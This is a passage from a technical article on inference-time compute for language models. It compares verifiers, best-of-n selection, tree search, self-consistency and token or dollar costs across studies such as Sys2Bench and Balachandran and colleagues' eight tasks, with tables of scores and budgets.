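A second check can also help. If its errors are independent of the first's, 40.5 right and 9.5 wrong answers survive both checks on average, so the pool is 81 percent right. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating grading criteria, has a language model judge each criterion three times, citing variability in the model's judgments. Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

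### Microsoft Research's eight tasks

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a perfect verifier could improve real models' scores. It tested four conventional models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) and five reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking). All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

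Two of the eight tasks are competition mathematics (AIME and Omni-MATH), and a third, GPQA, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. The other five are calendar planning, questions about mazes, questions about the relative positions of objects on a map, and two problems that Balachandran and colleagues generated, 3SAT and the travelling-salesman problem. In 3SAT, the solver has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied, and in the travelling-salesman problem, it has to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

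They ran each model five times on nearly every task and scored the runs by the average, a majority vote, best-of-5 and worst-of-5. Worst-of-5 was generally 10 to 20 points below the average, so a model's score in any single run depends a good deal on luck. They stress the comparison between a conventional model's best-of-5 score and the best reasoning model's average score, which the table shows for GPT-4o, in percent.

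| Task | Form of the answer | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best-of-5 | Best reasoning model, average | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Whole number | 7.3 | 13.3 | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| 3SAT | Values for the variables | 13.0 | 35.1 | 96.1 | 61.0 |
| Omni-MATH | Open | 26.9 | 40.1 | 85.0 | 44.9 |
| Travelling salesman | Route | 10.2 | 19.6 | 56.4 | 36.8 |
| Calendar planning | Time slot | 27.9 | 59.2 | 88.5 | 29.3 |
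| Maze | Multiple choice | 45.1 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 11.7 |
| Spatial map | Multiple choice | 66.4 | 78.2 | 83.8 | 5.6 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 48.1 | 74.2 | 77.7 | 3.5 |

The three smallest gaps in the table belong to the three multiple-choice tasks, so the format probably explains much of the pattern. GPQA questions have four options, so someone guessing at random would get a best-of-5 score of 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 76 percent, slightly above GPT-4o's. Balachandran and colleagues infer from the 3.5-point gap on GPQA that fairly simple training could have taught a conventional model to pick out its own best answer and so match the reasoning models there. But five attempts will often include the right option whether or not the model understands the question, and a verifier would need to know the science to pick it out.

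The scores also show that difficulty varies widely between problems. If GPT-4o had a 13 percent chance on every 3SAT problem, five attempts would solve half of them, but it solved 35 percent. On GPQA, o3-mini's average was 77.7 percent and its best-of-5 score was 87.4 percent, so it missed about 25 of the 198 questions on all five attempts.

#### Up to 256 attempts

Balachandran and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and o1 many more attempts at AIME 2025 and at two sets of 100 travelling-salesman problems, one easy and one hard. With up to 256 calls, GPT-4o's best-of-n accuracy rose from 42 to 95 percent on the easy set, nearly matching o1, but barely changed on the hard set. On AIME, each doubling of the number of calls raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

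The number of possible routes may explain much of the contrast. The study's graphs have 6 to 13 cities, which allow from 60 to about 240 million different round trips. With 6 cities, 256 random guesses would include the shortest trip 99 percent of the time.

In a second set-up, the model got feedback after each failed attempt. The same model wrote the feedback, having seen the correct answer, but did not reveal that answer. For GPT-4o, which had up to 32 calls, feedback worked better than independent attempts on the easy travelling-salesman problems and worse on AIME, perhaps because GPT-4o is worse at spotting a flaw in competition mathematics than in a short route. The reasoning model, o1, gained more from feedback than from independent attempts.

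#### Why these scores are upper bounds

Best-of-5 uses the answer key to pick the answer, and nobody has the key to a new question. The critic also had the key, and the model revised only its wrong answers. A model that also revises its correct answers can make them wrong. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a model trained to revise its own work changed about 38 percent of its correct answers to incorrect ones at the next revision.

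How close a real system could get to the bound varies by task. On 3SAT, a short program can check a proposed assignment against every clause. Balachandran and colleagues point out that checking whether a route is the shortest is as hard as finding the shortest one. But a program can still add up the distances of several candidate routes and keep the shortest valid one. This selects the best route whenever it is among the candidates, so it reaches the best-of-n score exactly, though the program can't determine when to stop sampling. On GPQA, no program can verify the answers.

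The bound applies only to choosing among a model's own attempts. In every row of the table, the best reasoning model's average is higher than GPT-4o's best-of-5 score, so changing what a model writes can raise scores more than choosing perfectly among five of its answers.

### How good a real verifier has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared real verifiers with a perfect one on the same problems. CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, wrote five programs per problem, and a second model scored each one. The highest-scoring program became the answer, a method they call re-ranking. The programs were database queries for two of the test sets, Spider and Bird, and Python solutions for the third, GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-3.5 did the scoring.

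| Test set | One answer, no selection | GPT-3.5 reads the programs | GPT-3.5 also sees whether they run and what they return | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Bird | 16.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.4 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 64.1 |

On Spider, GPT-3.5's selections were worse than no selection when it only read the queries, but better when it also saw the results of running them. One reason is that language models sometimes prefer a query that doesn't work at all. Chen, White and colleagues examined 50 errors that CodeLlama made as a judge, and half were of this kind. With execution results, GPT-3.5 captured a little over half of the possible gain on both database sets and a third of it on GSM8K. A Python program based on a misreading of a word problem usually still runs and prints a number, so running it reveals little.

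They also built an artificial judge that used the answer key but inverted its score at a set rate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when this judge was right 80 percent of the time or less, and better when it was right about 90 percent of the time. Real judges were mostly less accurate than that. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher 94 percent of the time on GSM8K, but only about 76 percent on the database sets.

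Tree search needs a better judge than re-ranking does because it acts on the scores while the program is still incomplete. If a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search commits to it and explores few alternatives. With the best real judge on Spider, tree search solved 67.5 percent of the problems and re-ranking solved 70.3 percent, and tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

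The 90 percent threshold shouldn't be applied unchanged to other tasks. By the earlier calculation, if a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, 94 percent of the answers it accepts are right when the model is right 62 percent of the time, as on Spider. When the model is right 16 percent of the time, as on Bird, only 63 percent of the accepted answers are right.

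### Trained verifiers on mathematics

The best results for extra computation come from mathematics, with verifiers trained for the purpose. Snell and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Their verifier was a process reward model trained without human labels. They had PaLM 2 complete solutions from many intermediate steps and used the results to estimate how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer.

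They compared three ways of using the verifier: best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search. Their best-of-N gives each final answer the total score of all the solutions that reach it. Lookahead search is a beam search that extends each partial solution a few steps further before scoring it.

Beam search was clearly better with a small budget, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell below best-of-N. Lookahead, the most powerful search, generally did worst for the same budget. Snell and colleagues think the searches were exploiting the verifier's mistakes, which a stronger search is better at finding. Some of the solutions they found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

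The effect depended on how hard a problem was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by PaLM 2's success rate. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress, as expected if the chance of a right answer is close to zero.

They then chose the best method separately for each group. This nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions per problem where best-of-N needed 64. They sorted the problems by sampling 2,048 solutions to each, and did not count that computation in the comparison. They found that a small model with extra computation could beat one about 14 times larger on easy and medium problems, but the larger model was usually better on the hardest.

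Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, got similar results with their own tree search, guided by a reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model using this search beat a 34-billion-parameter model using majority voting on MATH at every computation budget. They also found larger gains on harder problems, which seems to contradict the finding of no progress on the hardest group. But they used the dataset's own difficulty levels, and a model may still be able to solve problems that the dataset's writers rated hard.

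*OptScale* compares a trained verifier with voting as the number of samples grows. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 60 percent with voting, whether over 8 answers or 64. When a trained mathematics verifier chose the answer, the model scored 70 percent with 8 answers and 80 percent with 64. Ten points is three problems, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain, but more samples cannot improve a vote that has settled on the most common answer. The verifier added little where the model was already strong. On MATH, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with eight samples scored 95.2 percent with voting and 94.6 percent with the verifier.

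#### Why Sys2Bench looks less favourable

The two studies tested different things, although Parashar and colleagues contrast their results with those of Snell and colleagues. Tree of Thoughts in Sys2Bench relied on the model's own ratings of its partial solutions, usually on a scale of 1 to 10. Snell and colleagues expected such an approach to fail, so they trained their models to verify and revise. They wrote that even strong models of the time could do neither well when only prompted.

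The choice of problems also mattered. Snell and colleagues picked MATH because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. PaLM 2's accuracy on MATH was also neither negligible nor near the maximum. Sys2Bench includes HotPotQA, where Parashar and colleagues attribute many errors to the extra facts from a search, and GSM8K, where the larger models have almost no room to improve. Snell and colleagues also matched the method to each problem's difficulty, while Parashar and colleagues ran each technique at one setting.

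Both sets of results can therefore be right. Extra computation helped on mathematics with a trained verifier, and its effect varied widely across eleven tasks without one. Giving the eleven tasks trained verifiers would show whether the tasks or the verifier matters more. Newer methods are still mostly tested on mathematics and similar tasks. In *A Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Framework for Adaptive Inference-Time Reasoning*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) search separately over a solution's plan and its execution, and test the method on mathematics and code.

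### Do the gains follow verifiability?

If extra computation needs a verifier to improve accuracy, categories with easily checked answers should gain the most. The table ranks the five Sys2Bench categories from most to least checkable. The last column shows the average change in accuracy from chain of thought to Tree of Thoughts, for GPT-4o in the logic row and GPT-4o-mini in the others.

| Category | What a program can check from the question alone | Change with Tree of Thoughts |
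|---|---|---|
| Planning | The whole answer, from the rules and the goal | +2 points |
| Algorithms | The whole answer in the Game of 24; in bin packing, everything except whether fewer bins would do | +26 |
| Logic | Each deduction, once someone has put it into formal logic | −59 |
| Arithmetic | The sums, but not the reading of the story | +3 |
| Common sense | Almost nothing | −8 |

The gains don't follow the ranking. The order of the top two rows is debatable, but no reasonable order puts logic below common sense.

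One reason is that Tree of Thoughts never used most of these checks. A program could have tested every Blocksworld plan, but the search relied on the model's ratings instead. Checking a step also doesn't always show whether it is useful, since a deduction in ProntoQA can be valid without helping to reach the answer. And a verifier can't help if no candidate is right. A program can check a Rubik's Cube solution almost instantly, but the models almost never produced a correct one.

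Models can also improve without a verifier. StrategyQA has none, yet the 70B Llama model gained about 20 points there with Tree of Thoughts. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the search produced useful facts, which the Llama models could turn into a yes or no. If so, the search helped by gathering material, without checking anything. This doesn't always happen, since the GPT models got worse on the same questions. On the Game of 24, however, GPT-4o gained 48 points using only its own ratings.

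Balachandran and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on 3SAT than on the travelling-salesman problem, and they suggest this is because 3SAT answers are easier to check. o3-mini, for example, scored 96.1 percent on the first and 56.4 percent on the second. The size of the search could explain the gap equally well. Their largest 3SAT problems have 15 variables and so 32,768 possible assignments, compared with 240 million routes through 13 cities. Also, not all 3SAT answers are easy to check, because some of the problems have no solution and no single assignment can prove that.

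The experiment by Chen, White and colleagues is a better test because it changed the information available to the judge while keeping the judge and the five candidate programs the same. Being able to run the programs added 8.7 points on Spider, 4.3 on Bird and 0.6 on GSM8K. This supports a narrower claim than the one about categories, namely that the model's chance of producing a right answer limits how much selection can add, and that verifiability affects how much of that gain a method can achieve.

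### Verifiers for answers that no program can check

Researchers who train models often use "verifier" to mean a scorer that needs the answer key. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists exact matching for HotPotQA, a mathematics checker for GSM8K and, for CommonsenseQA, a Llama model that compares the answer with the correct one. A method couldn't use these on a new question whose answer isn't known.

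One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model judges the answer against each criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested such judges against people on 500 general and 500 expert prompts. It measured AUC, the chance that the judge scores a case that people marked as meeting a criterion higher than one they marked as failing it. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges averaged 0.81 on the general prompts and 0.77 on the expert ones, so they were less reliable where a user would most need them. The criteria in this test came from people, but a method facing a new question would also have to produce its own.

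Much of the recent evidence on rubrics comes from software tasks where the judge doesn't run the code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a system that explores a code base, writes a rubric for the requested change and uses it to choose among 16 attempts. With one model's attempts, the system solved 40.6 percent of the tasks, against 37.1 percent for the best verifier that scored the changes directly. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), the agent solved 75.5 percent of 500 tasks with no checking and 75.3 percent when it checked each of its own steps, which more than tripled the cost. With a trained verifier that wrote a rubric and judged only about 3 percent of the steps, the agent solved 77.2 percent and the cost rose by 9 percent.

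Rubrics help less with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that giving the judge a rubric or a correct proof made no significant overall difference. Combining several judges generally did no better than using the best single judge, and judging step by step was no better than judging the whole proof.

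Another approach is to have a system write small checking programs. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) applies this to mathematics, code, function calls and instruction following. One of its starting checks for mathematics tests whether the final number matches a result stated near the end of the working. This can catch a copying error, but it will pass a wrong solution that is internally consistent. A similar check would also pass a StrategyQA answer that follows from a false date.

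## Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that makes fifty attempts at a problem will often beat a method that makes one, so the result is weak evidence that it is the better method. To find out whether a technique adds anything beyond the extra computation, researchers have to give the methods they compare the same amount of computation, which requires a common unit for measuring it.

### Units of cost

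Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, discuss three units. The simplest is the number of calls to the model, which a researcher can roughly work out before the experiment starts. The second is the total number of tokens, *t* = n<sub>I</sub> + n<sub>O</sub>, where n<sub>I</sub> counts the input tokens that the model reads and n<sub>O</sub> the output tokens that it writes. The third is money:

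c = α<sub>1</sub>n<sub>I</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>n<sub>O</sub>

Here α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> are the provider's prices per input and output token. When a method samples several answers from one prompt, the prompt counts once and each answer counts separately. Elapsed time is a fourth unit, and the one a waiting user notices most.

Comparing methods by number of calls can be very misleading, because one call may return a single word or a very long chain of reasoning. To show this, Wang, Jain and colleagues invented a strategy in which each call asked GPT-3.5 for four solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The strategy seemed to beat self-consistency when compared by number of calls, but never when compared by tokens.

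Comparing methods by tokens and by money can also give different results, since most providers charge more for output than for input. The table uses invented figures to compare a vote over five chains with a search that generates few tokens but has a judge read many. The last column gives cost as a multiple of the price of one input token.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens | Cost if output is five times as expensive |
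|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Search with a judge | 6,000 | 500 | 6,500 | 8,500 |

The vote uses fewer tokens, but the search costs less money. They cost the same when the ratio *r* of output price to input price is 3.33, the solution to 1,000 + 2,000*r* = 6,000 + 500*r*. *Think or Remember* (2026) gives a general formula for this break-even ratio. Without its extra term for the cost of attention, the formula is 1 − ΔN ÷ ΔG, where ΔN is the difference in total tokens and ΔG the difference in output tokens. In the example that is 1 − (−3,500 ÷ 1,500), or 3.33 again. The formula reprices completed runs, so anyone who changes the prompt or settings in response to a new price has to run both methods again.

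Many providers also discount cached input, which is text that the model processed in an earlier call. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down spending on software tasks in which a model works over many turns, using the list prices of the Kimi K3 model. At the low thinking setting, cached input made up 89.9 percent of the tokens and 26.8 percent of the bill, while output made up 3.6 percent of the tokens and 53.6 percent of the bill. These shares imply that an output token cost about five times as much as a fresh input token and fifty times as much as a cached one. The total token count for such a run mostly reflects how often earlier text was sent back to the model.

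### What the Sys2Bench techniques cost

Parashar and colleagues counted tokens for three tasks on their smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Technique | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, tokens | Blocksworld, accuracy | Blocksworld, tokens | Game of 24, accuracy | Game of 24, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 79.8 | 19,000 | 3.5 | 32,000 | 6.0 | 8,000 |
| Self-consistency | 86.7 | 240,000 | 4.5 | 170,000 | 6.0 | 40,000 |
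| Tree of Thoughts | 60.0 | 4.4 million | 13.9 | 1.1 million | 1.0 | 36 million |
| RAP | 87.3 | 9.9 million | 46.8 | 490,000 | 1.0 | 15 million |

The paper describes these as tokens generated "per task", which almost certainly means per dataset rather than per problem. A chain of thought for the Game of 24 is three short lines and an expression, so 8,000 tokens would be far too many for one puzzle. Spread over 100 puzzles, they come to 80 each. The paper also reports that Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4o cost about $60 for 100 puzzles. If each puzzle had used 36 million tokens, the total would have been 3.6 billion, at a price of less than two cents per million tokens, when GPT-4o cost dollars per million.

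Some of the counts look odd. Self-consistency draws five chains, so it should use about five times as many tokens as one chain. It does on Blocksworld and the Game of 24, but on GSM8K the ratio is nearly 13. The two GSM8K counts may come from different numbers of problems. Tree of Thoughts used 360,000 tokens per Game of 24 puzzle, or about 1,700 for each of the 210 calls calculated earlier, which is a lot for a call that lists a few steps or rates one. Either the 8B model wrote long outputs, or this count includes the prompts, which the 80-token figure for chain of thought clearly doesn't.

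These doubts don't affect the largest gaps. On GSM8K, RAP used about 41 times as many tokens as self-consistency and scored 0.6 points higher. On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts used 4,500 times as many tokens as a single chain and solved fewer puzzles. On Blocksworld, RAP used fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts and was far more accurate.

Parashar and colleagues conclude that using more tokens does not mean better performance. The table supports that, but it can't show which technique performs best with a given number of tokens, because self-consistency always used five chains. On GSM8K, RAP used about as many tokens as 200 chains would have. Nobody knows how self-consistency would have scored with 200 chains, but with five it trailed RAP by only 0.6 points.

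On Blocksworld, by contrast, the extra tokens alone probably don't explain RAP's lead, although the margin isn't wide. The tokens RAP used would have been enough for about 14 chains, each with a 3.5 percent chance of success. If every problem were equally hard and a perfect verifier picked the answer, 14 chains would solve 1 − 0.965<sup>14</sup>, or 39 percent, of the problems. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure, and RAP solved 46.8 percent. If RAP's token count leaves out its prompts, an equal budget would allow more chains, and 18 would be enough to match RAP in this idealized case.

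Tree of Thoughts also did worst on the Game of 24 with the 8B model. With GPT-4o it solved 62 percent of the puzzles, so the $60 comes to about a dollar per solved puzzle. Parashar and colleagues published no token counts for the larger models, on which tree search did best.

### Giving self-consistency the same budget

Wang, Jain and colleagues ran the comparison that Sys2Bench lacks. Their models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, so the scores are history. They drew 100 problems from each of five datasets, among them GSM8K and HotPotQA, and allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per problem. They mainly compared three methods:

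- **Self-consistency** took a vote over 20 chains.
- **Multi-agent debate** had six copies of the model answer, read each other's answers and answer again, for three rounds and 18 calls.
- **Reflexion** had the model attempt the problem, judge the attempt, write a note on what went wrong and try again. Ten attempts and nine notes make 19 calls.

Self-consistency usually beat the other two at the same budget, but only matched them on HotPotQA. Self-consistency with ordinary chains of thought also beat three other prompting methods in most cases, with HotPotQA again the exception. One of these methods has the model plan before it solves the problem, another has it break the problem into smaller questions, and the third has it use its earlier answers as hints.

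The first round of debate is identical to a vote over six chains. After that the gains slowed, and Wang, Jain and colleagues found that the answers became less varied with every round, which makes the group more likely to settle on a wrong one. Each round also cost more than the last because every copy had to read what the others had written. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models the effect of this reading. If the copies share one limited text window, each new copy leaves less room for thinking, and past some group size accuracy collapses. The best group size depends on prices, since cheap input makes it worthwhile to read more messages.

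Reflexion did worst. It beat self-consistency by a wide margin when an oracle told it whether an attempt was right, but GPT-4's own judgement was a poor substitute. When asked to check its own GSM8K answers, GPT-4 accepted 99.2 percent of the correct ones but rejected only 15.6 percent of the wrong ones. On HotPotQA it rejected 2.9 percent of the wrong ones. Methods that use an oracle should therefore be compared only with each other.

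Self-judgement output is cheap, since a "yes" or "no" is one token. Wang, Jain and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's confidence in it, which improved mathematics scores on GSM8K and MATH. However, the judge has to read every answer again, and this raised total costs considerably. Caching removes much of the extra cost, so whether the technique is worthwhile depends partly on how the provider bills.

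#### The exception

On the Game of 24 with GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts solved 74 percent of the puzzles, while a vote over 100 chains solved 17 percent. Adding more chains to the vote would not have helped, because its score had stopped rising well before 100.

Voting is the wrong baseline for this puzzle, though, because correct answers take many forms and a program can check them. At least one of the 100 chains was right on 56 percent of the puzzles, so checking every chain would have solved 56 percent. Tree of Thoughts cost $1.60 per puzzle at 2023 prices. If a GPT-4 chain is about 80 tokens long, the same money would buy more than 300 chains, but the study doesn't report how many puzzles those would solve.

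Wang, Jain and colleagues write that Tree of Thoughts lags well behind self-consistency with GPT-3.5. The results in their appendix only partly support this. At least one of self-consistency's 100 chains was right on 46 percent of the puzzles, compared with 35 percent for the final candidates of the tree search. But the answer chosen by self-consistency's vote was right on 4 percent of the puzzles, compared with 25 percent for the answer the tree search ranked first.

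The search's budget covers both proposing steps and rating them. With GPT-4 in both roles, the search solved 76 percent of 100 puzzles for $159.87. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, it solved 72 percent for $33.53. With an evaluator that chose at random, it solved only 4 percent, so the search needs useful ratings, but a cheaper model can provide them almost as well.

### Six methods under a token budget

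Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on eight tasks in *Bag of Tricks for Inference-time Computation of LLM Reasoning*, using two small models and what they call a fixed token budget. Step-level best-of-N samples several versions of each step and keeps the best. Self-refine has the model revise its own answer. The table shows percentage accuracy, with average tokens in brackets, for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on four of the tasks.

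| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ProntoQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 90.9 (1,462) | 70.2 (1,878) | 94.8 (1,271) | 44.5 (1,189) |
| Best-of-N | 90.5 (1,462) | 61.2 (1,827) | 96.2 (1,271) | 44.6 (1,189) |
| Step-level best-of-N | 89.7 (709) | 63.0 (1,162) | 92.8 (625) | 43.8 (1,055) |
| Beam search | 88.3 (1,341) | 49.2 (836) | 90.2 (1,089) | 44.3 (1,280) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 66.2 (1,416) | 26.2 (1,805) | 70.6 (2,582) | 42.6 (2,585) |
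| Self-refine | 86.1 (601) | 55.8 (947) | 58.4 (1,105) | 42.3 (316) |

Self-consistency scored highest or within 2.4 points of the best method on all eight tasks with both models. This agrees with what Wang, Jain and colleagues found, although the models, tasks and other methods compared were mostly different.

Token use varied despite the nominally fixed budget, from 232 tokens for one use of self-refine to 2,585 for one use of tree search. The counts also seem to leave out the judge's tokens, because best-of-N and self-consistency have exactly the same count on most tasks even though best-of-N needs a second model to score its answers. On the harder tasks, that model was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than four times the size of the one it was judging. Including the judge's tokens would make self-consistency look even better, because counting votes uses no tokens.

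Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Performance was mostly best at a temperature of 0.8, which raised it by 2.3 to 4.8 percent on four datasets. A good value for top-p, which limits the model to its most probable next tokens, raised it by 2.3 to 5.9 percent. The prompt had a much larger effect. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting over chains of thought scored 58.4 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for voting over answers without written-out steps. The improvements did not simply add up when Liu, Chao and colleagues combined them. Several methods in the table differ by less than these effects, so tuning one method and leaving the others on default settings could easily change the order.

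### What an equal budget leaves out

Setting up and tuning a method also takes work. Liu, Chao and colleagues used more than 20,000 hours of GPU time to find which settings work. RAP needs someone to define states and actions for every new task, while self-consistency needs only a way to read off the answer. A token count per problem includes none of this work, which hardly matters to a company that will run one task a million times but may determine which method someone with fifty problems should choose.

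**Cut-off answers.** A limit on output tokens can stop a model before it answers, and the scorer then records a mistake. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) allowed 512 tokens per GSM8K answer. The scorer found no final answer from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on 96 to 98 percent of the problems, and the model scored below 5 percent. A program that searched the whole reply found the right answer in about half of the cases. Manik and Wang blame a mismatch between the model's output format and the test. But the replies averaged about 2,000 characters, roughly what 512 tokens can hold, so the limit probably cut off most of them.

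Two methods that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. The chains in a vote can run in parallel, so the vote takes only as long as its slowest chain. The 210 calls that Tree of Thoughts makes on a Game of 24 puzzle fall into seven successive batches, with one for proposing and one for rating at each of three steps, and one for the final expression. RAP's rounds depend on each other, so ten rounds of three steps, with separate calls to propose, predict and rate, can take up to 90 batches.

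How a method divides its tokens can also change the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that several parallel attempts helped most on plain question answering and least on tasks where the model works in a changing environment, such as a computer terminal.

Model prices change quickly, so a cost in dollars can be out of date before the paper appears. Parashar and colleagues put the cost of reasoning models at up to 60 times that of ordinary ones. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price premium for reasoning models fell from 83 times to 0.51 times within two quarters, driven by the release of DeepSeek R1. If researchers report input, cached and output tokens separately, readers can apply current prices.

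A model's list price is a poor guide to what it costs to run, because models differ in how much text they generate. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a comparison of 336 pairings of models and tasks in which the model with the lower list price was the more expensive one about a third of the time. The cost of the same question also varied substantially from run to run, as Balachandran and colleagues had found in the Microsoft Research study. Harder questions cost more. In *GIM* (2026), a suite of tasks that each combine several mental skills, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty. The hardest items therefore account for a large share of the average cost and are the first affected by a per-problem limit.

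### Accuracy at several budgets

The ranking of methods at one budget can reverse at another, even when every method gets the same budget. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose treating accuracy as a function of the budget, G(B), the average score a method reaches when it may use at most *B*. Researchers must state the unit of *B* and separately report any resources that can't be converted into it. They must also count calls to a judge separately, because these can grow much faster than the number of answers. For example, comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 comparisons.

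*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published in 2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, argues that developers can "buy" accuracy, so a score reported without its cost is marketing. OpenAI's o3 solved 60.8 percent of the puzzles at $0.50 per puzzle, while o3-pro solved 59.3 percent at $4.16. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved about 33 percent, but Pro cost 15 times as much. Both o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro can be ruled out because, for each, another system is cheaper and more accurate. The choice between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

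McFadyen and colleagues argue that a test with a small fixed budget can miss much of the progress between older and newer models. They gave six models released from May 2025 to March 2026 a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The newer models' lead usually grew at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable.

Training can make curves cross. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning on mathematics with a limit on answer length, which is a common way to save money. Answers that reached the limit earned no reward. They then tested the models on 60 AIME problems at several limits. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B before and after training with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

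| Token limit in the test | Accuracy before training | Answers cut off before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 100% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 95% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 67% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 33% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 7% | 56.5% |

Training raised the model's score by 41 points in a test at 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22 points at 64,000. The trained model had learned to write short answers and kept doing so when the limit allowed longer ones. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced a similar model, trained with a 4,000-token limit, to continue past its first answer, its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens did not change. The same pattern appeared with models from Google and Nvidia.

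The untrained model rarely reached an answer at small budgets, which explains part of the gain there. On graduate-level science questions with a 4,000-token limit, making the untrained model stop and answer raised its accuracy by 56 points.

Shorter answers sometimes lose little accuracy. On the science questions, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored only 2.2 points below the original at the largest budget, and its answers averaged 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and answer length at several budgets, so that people choosing a model can judge whether shorter answers are worth the lost accuracy.

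People who run models on their own hardware may be limited mainly by memory. Manik and Wang tested seven open-weight models on four benchmarks with three kinds of prompt, and recorded accuracy, time and memory. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the best weighted score, 0.776. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.758 in about half the time and with less than a third of the memory, and the difference in score was not statistically significant. The smaller model was the best choice with a budget of 16, 24 or 48 gigabytes, and the larger one was best only when memory was unlimited. The larger model needs 48.07 gigabytes, so it exceeded the 48-gigabyte budget by just 0.07 gigabytes.

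## Which categories gain from longer reasoning

Whether longer reasoning raises accuracy depends heavily on the kind of problem. Kazemi and colleagues tested conventional and reasoning models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard in early 2025. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o, a conventional model, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model running at high effort, got right on six of the benchmark's 23 tasks.

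| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Work out totals or differences from a long list of possessions | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Temporal Sequences | Find the longest meeting that several people can attend, and how many slots allow it | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Combine newly defined operations in long expressions | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
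| Causal Understanding | Judge whether one thing caused another | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0 |
| Cartoon captions | Pick the caption that readers voted funniest out of ten | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Sarcasm | Decide whether each of three Reddit replies is sarcastic | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

With 200 questions per task, luck could explain some of the smaller differences. On sarcasm, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far apart two scores tend to be by chance alone) is about 4.6 points. The gap is three times that, so o3-mini was almost certainly worse. On the captions, the standard error is about 3.9 points and the gap is 7 points, which could be chance. Random guessing would score 10 percent on the captions and 12.5 percent on sarcasm.

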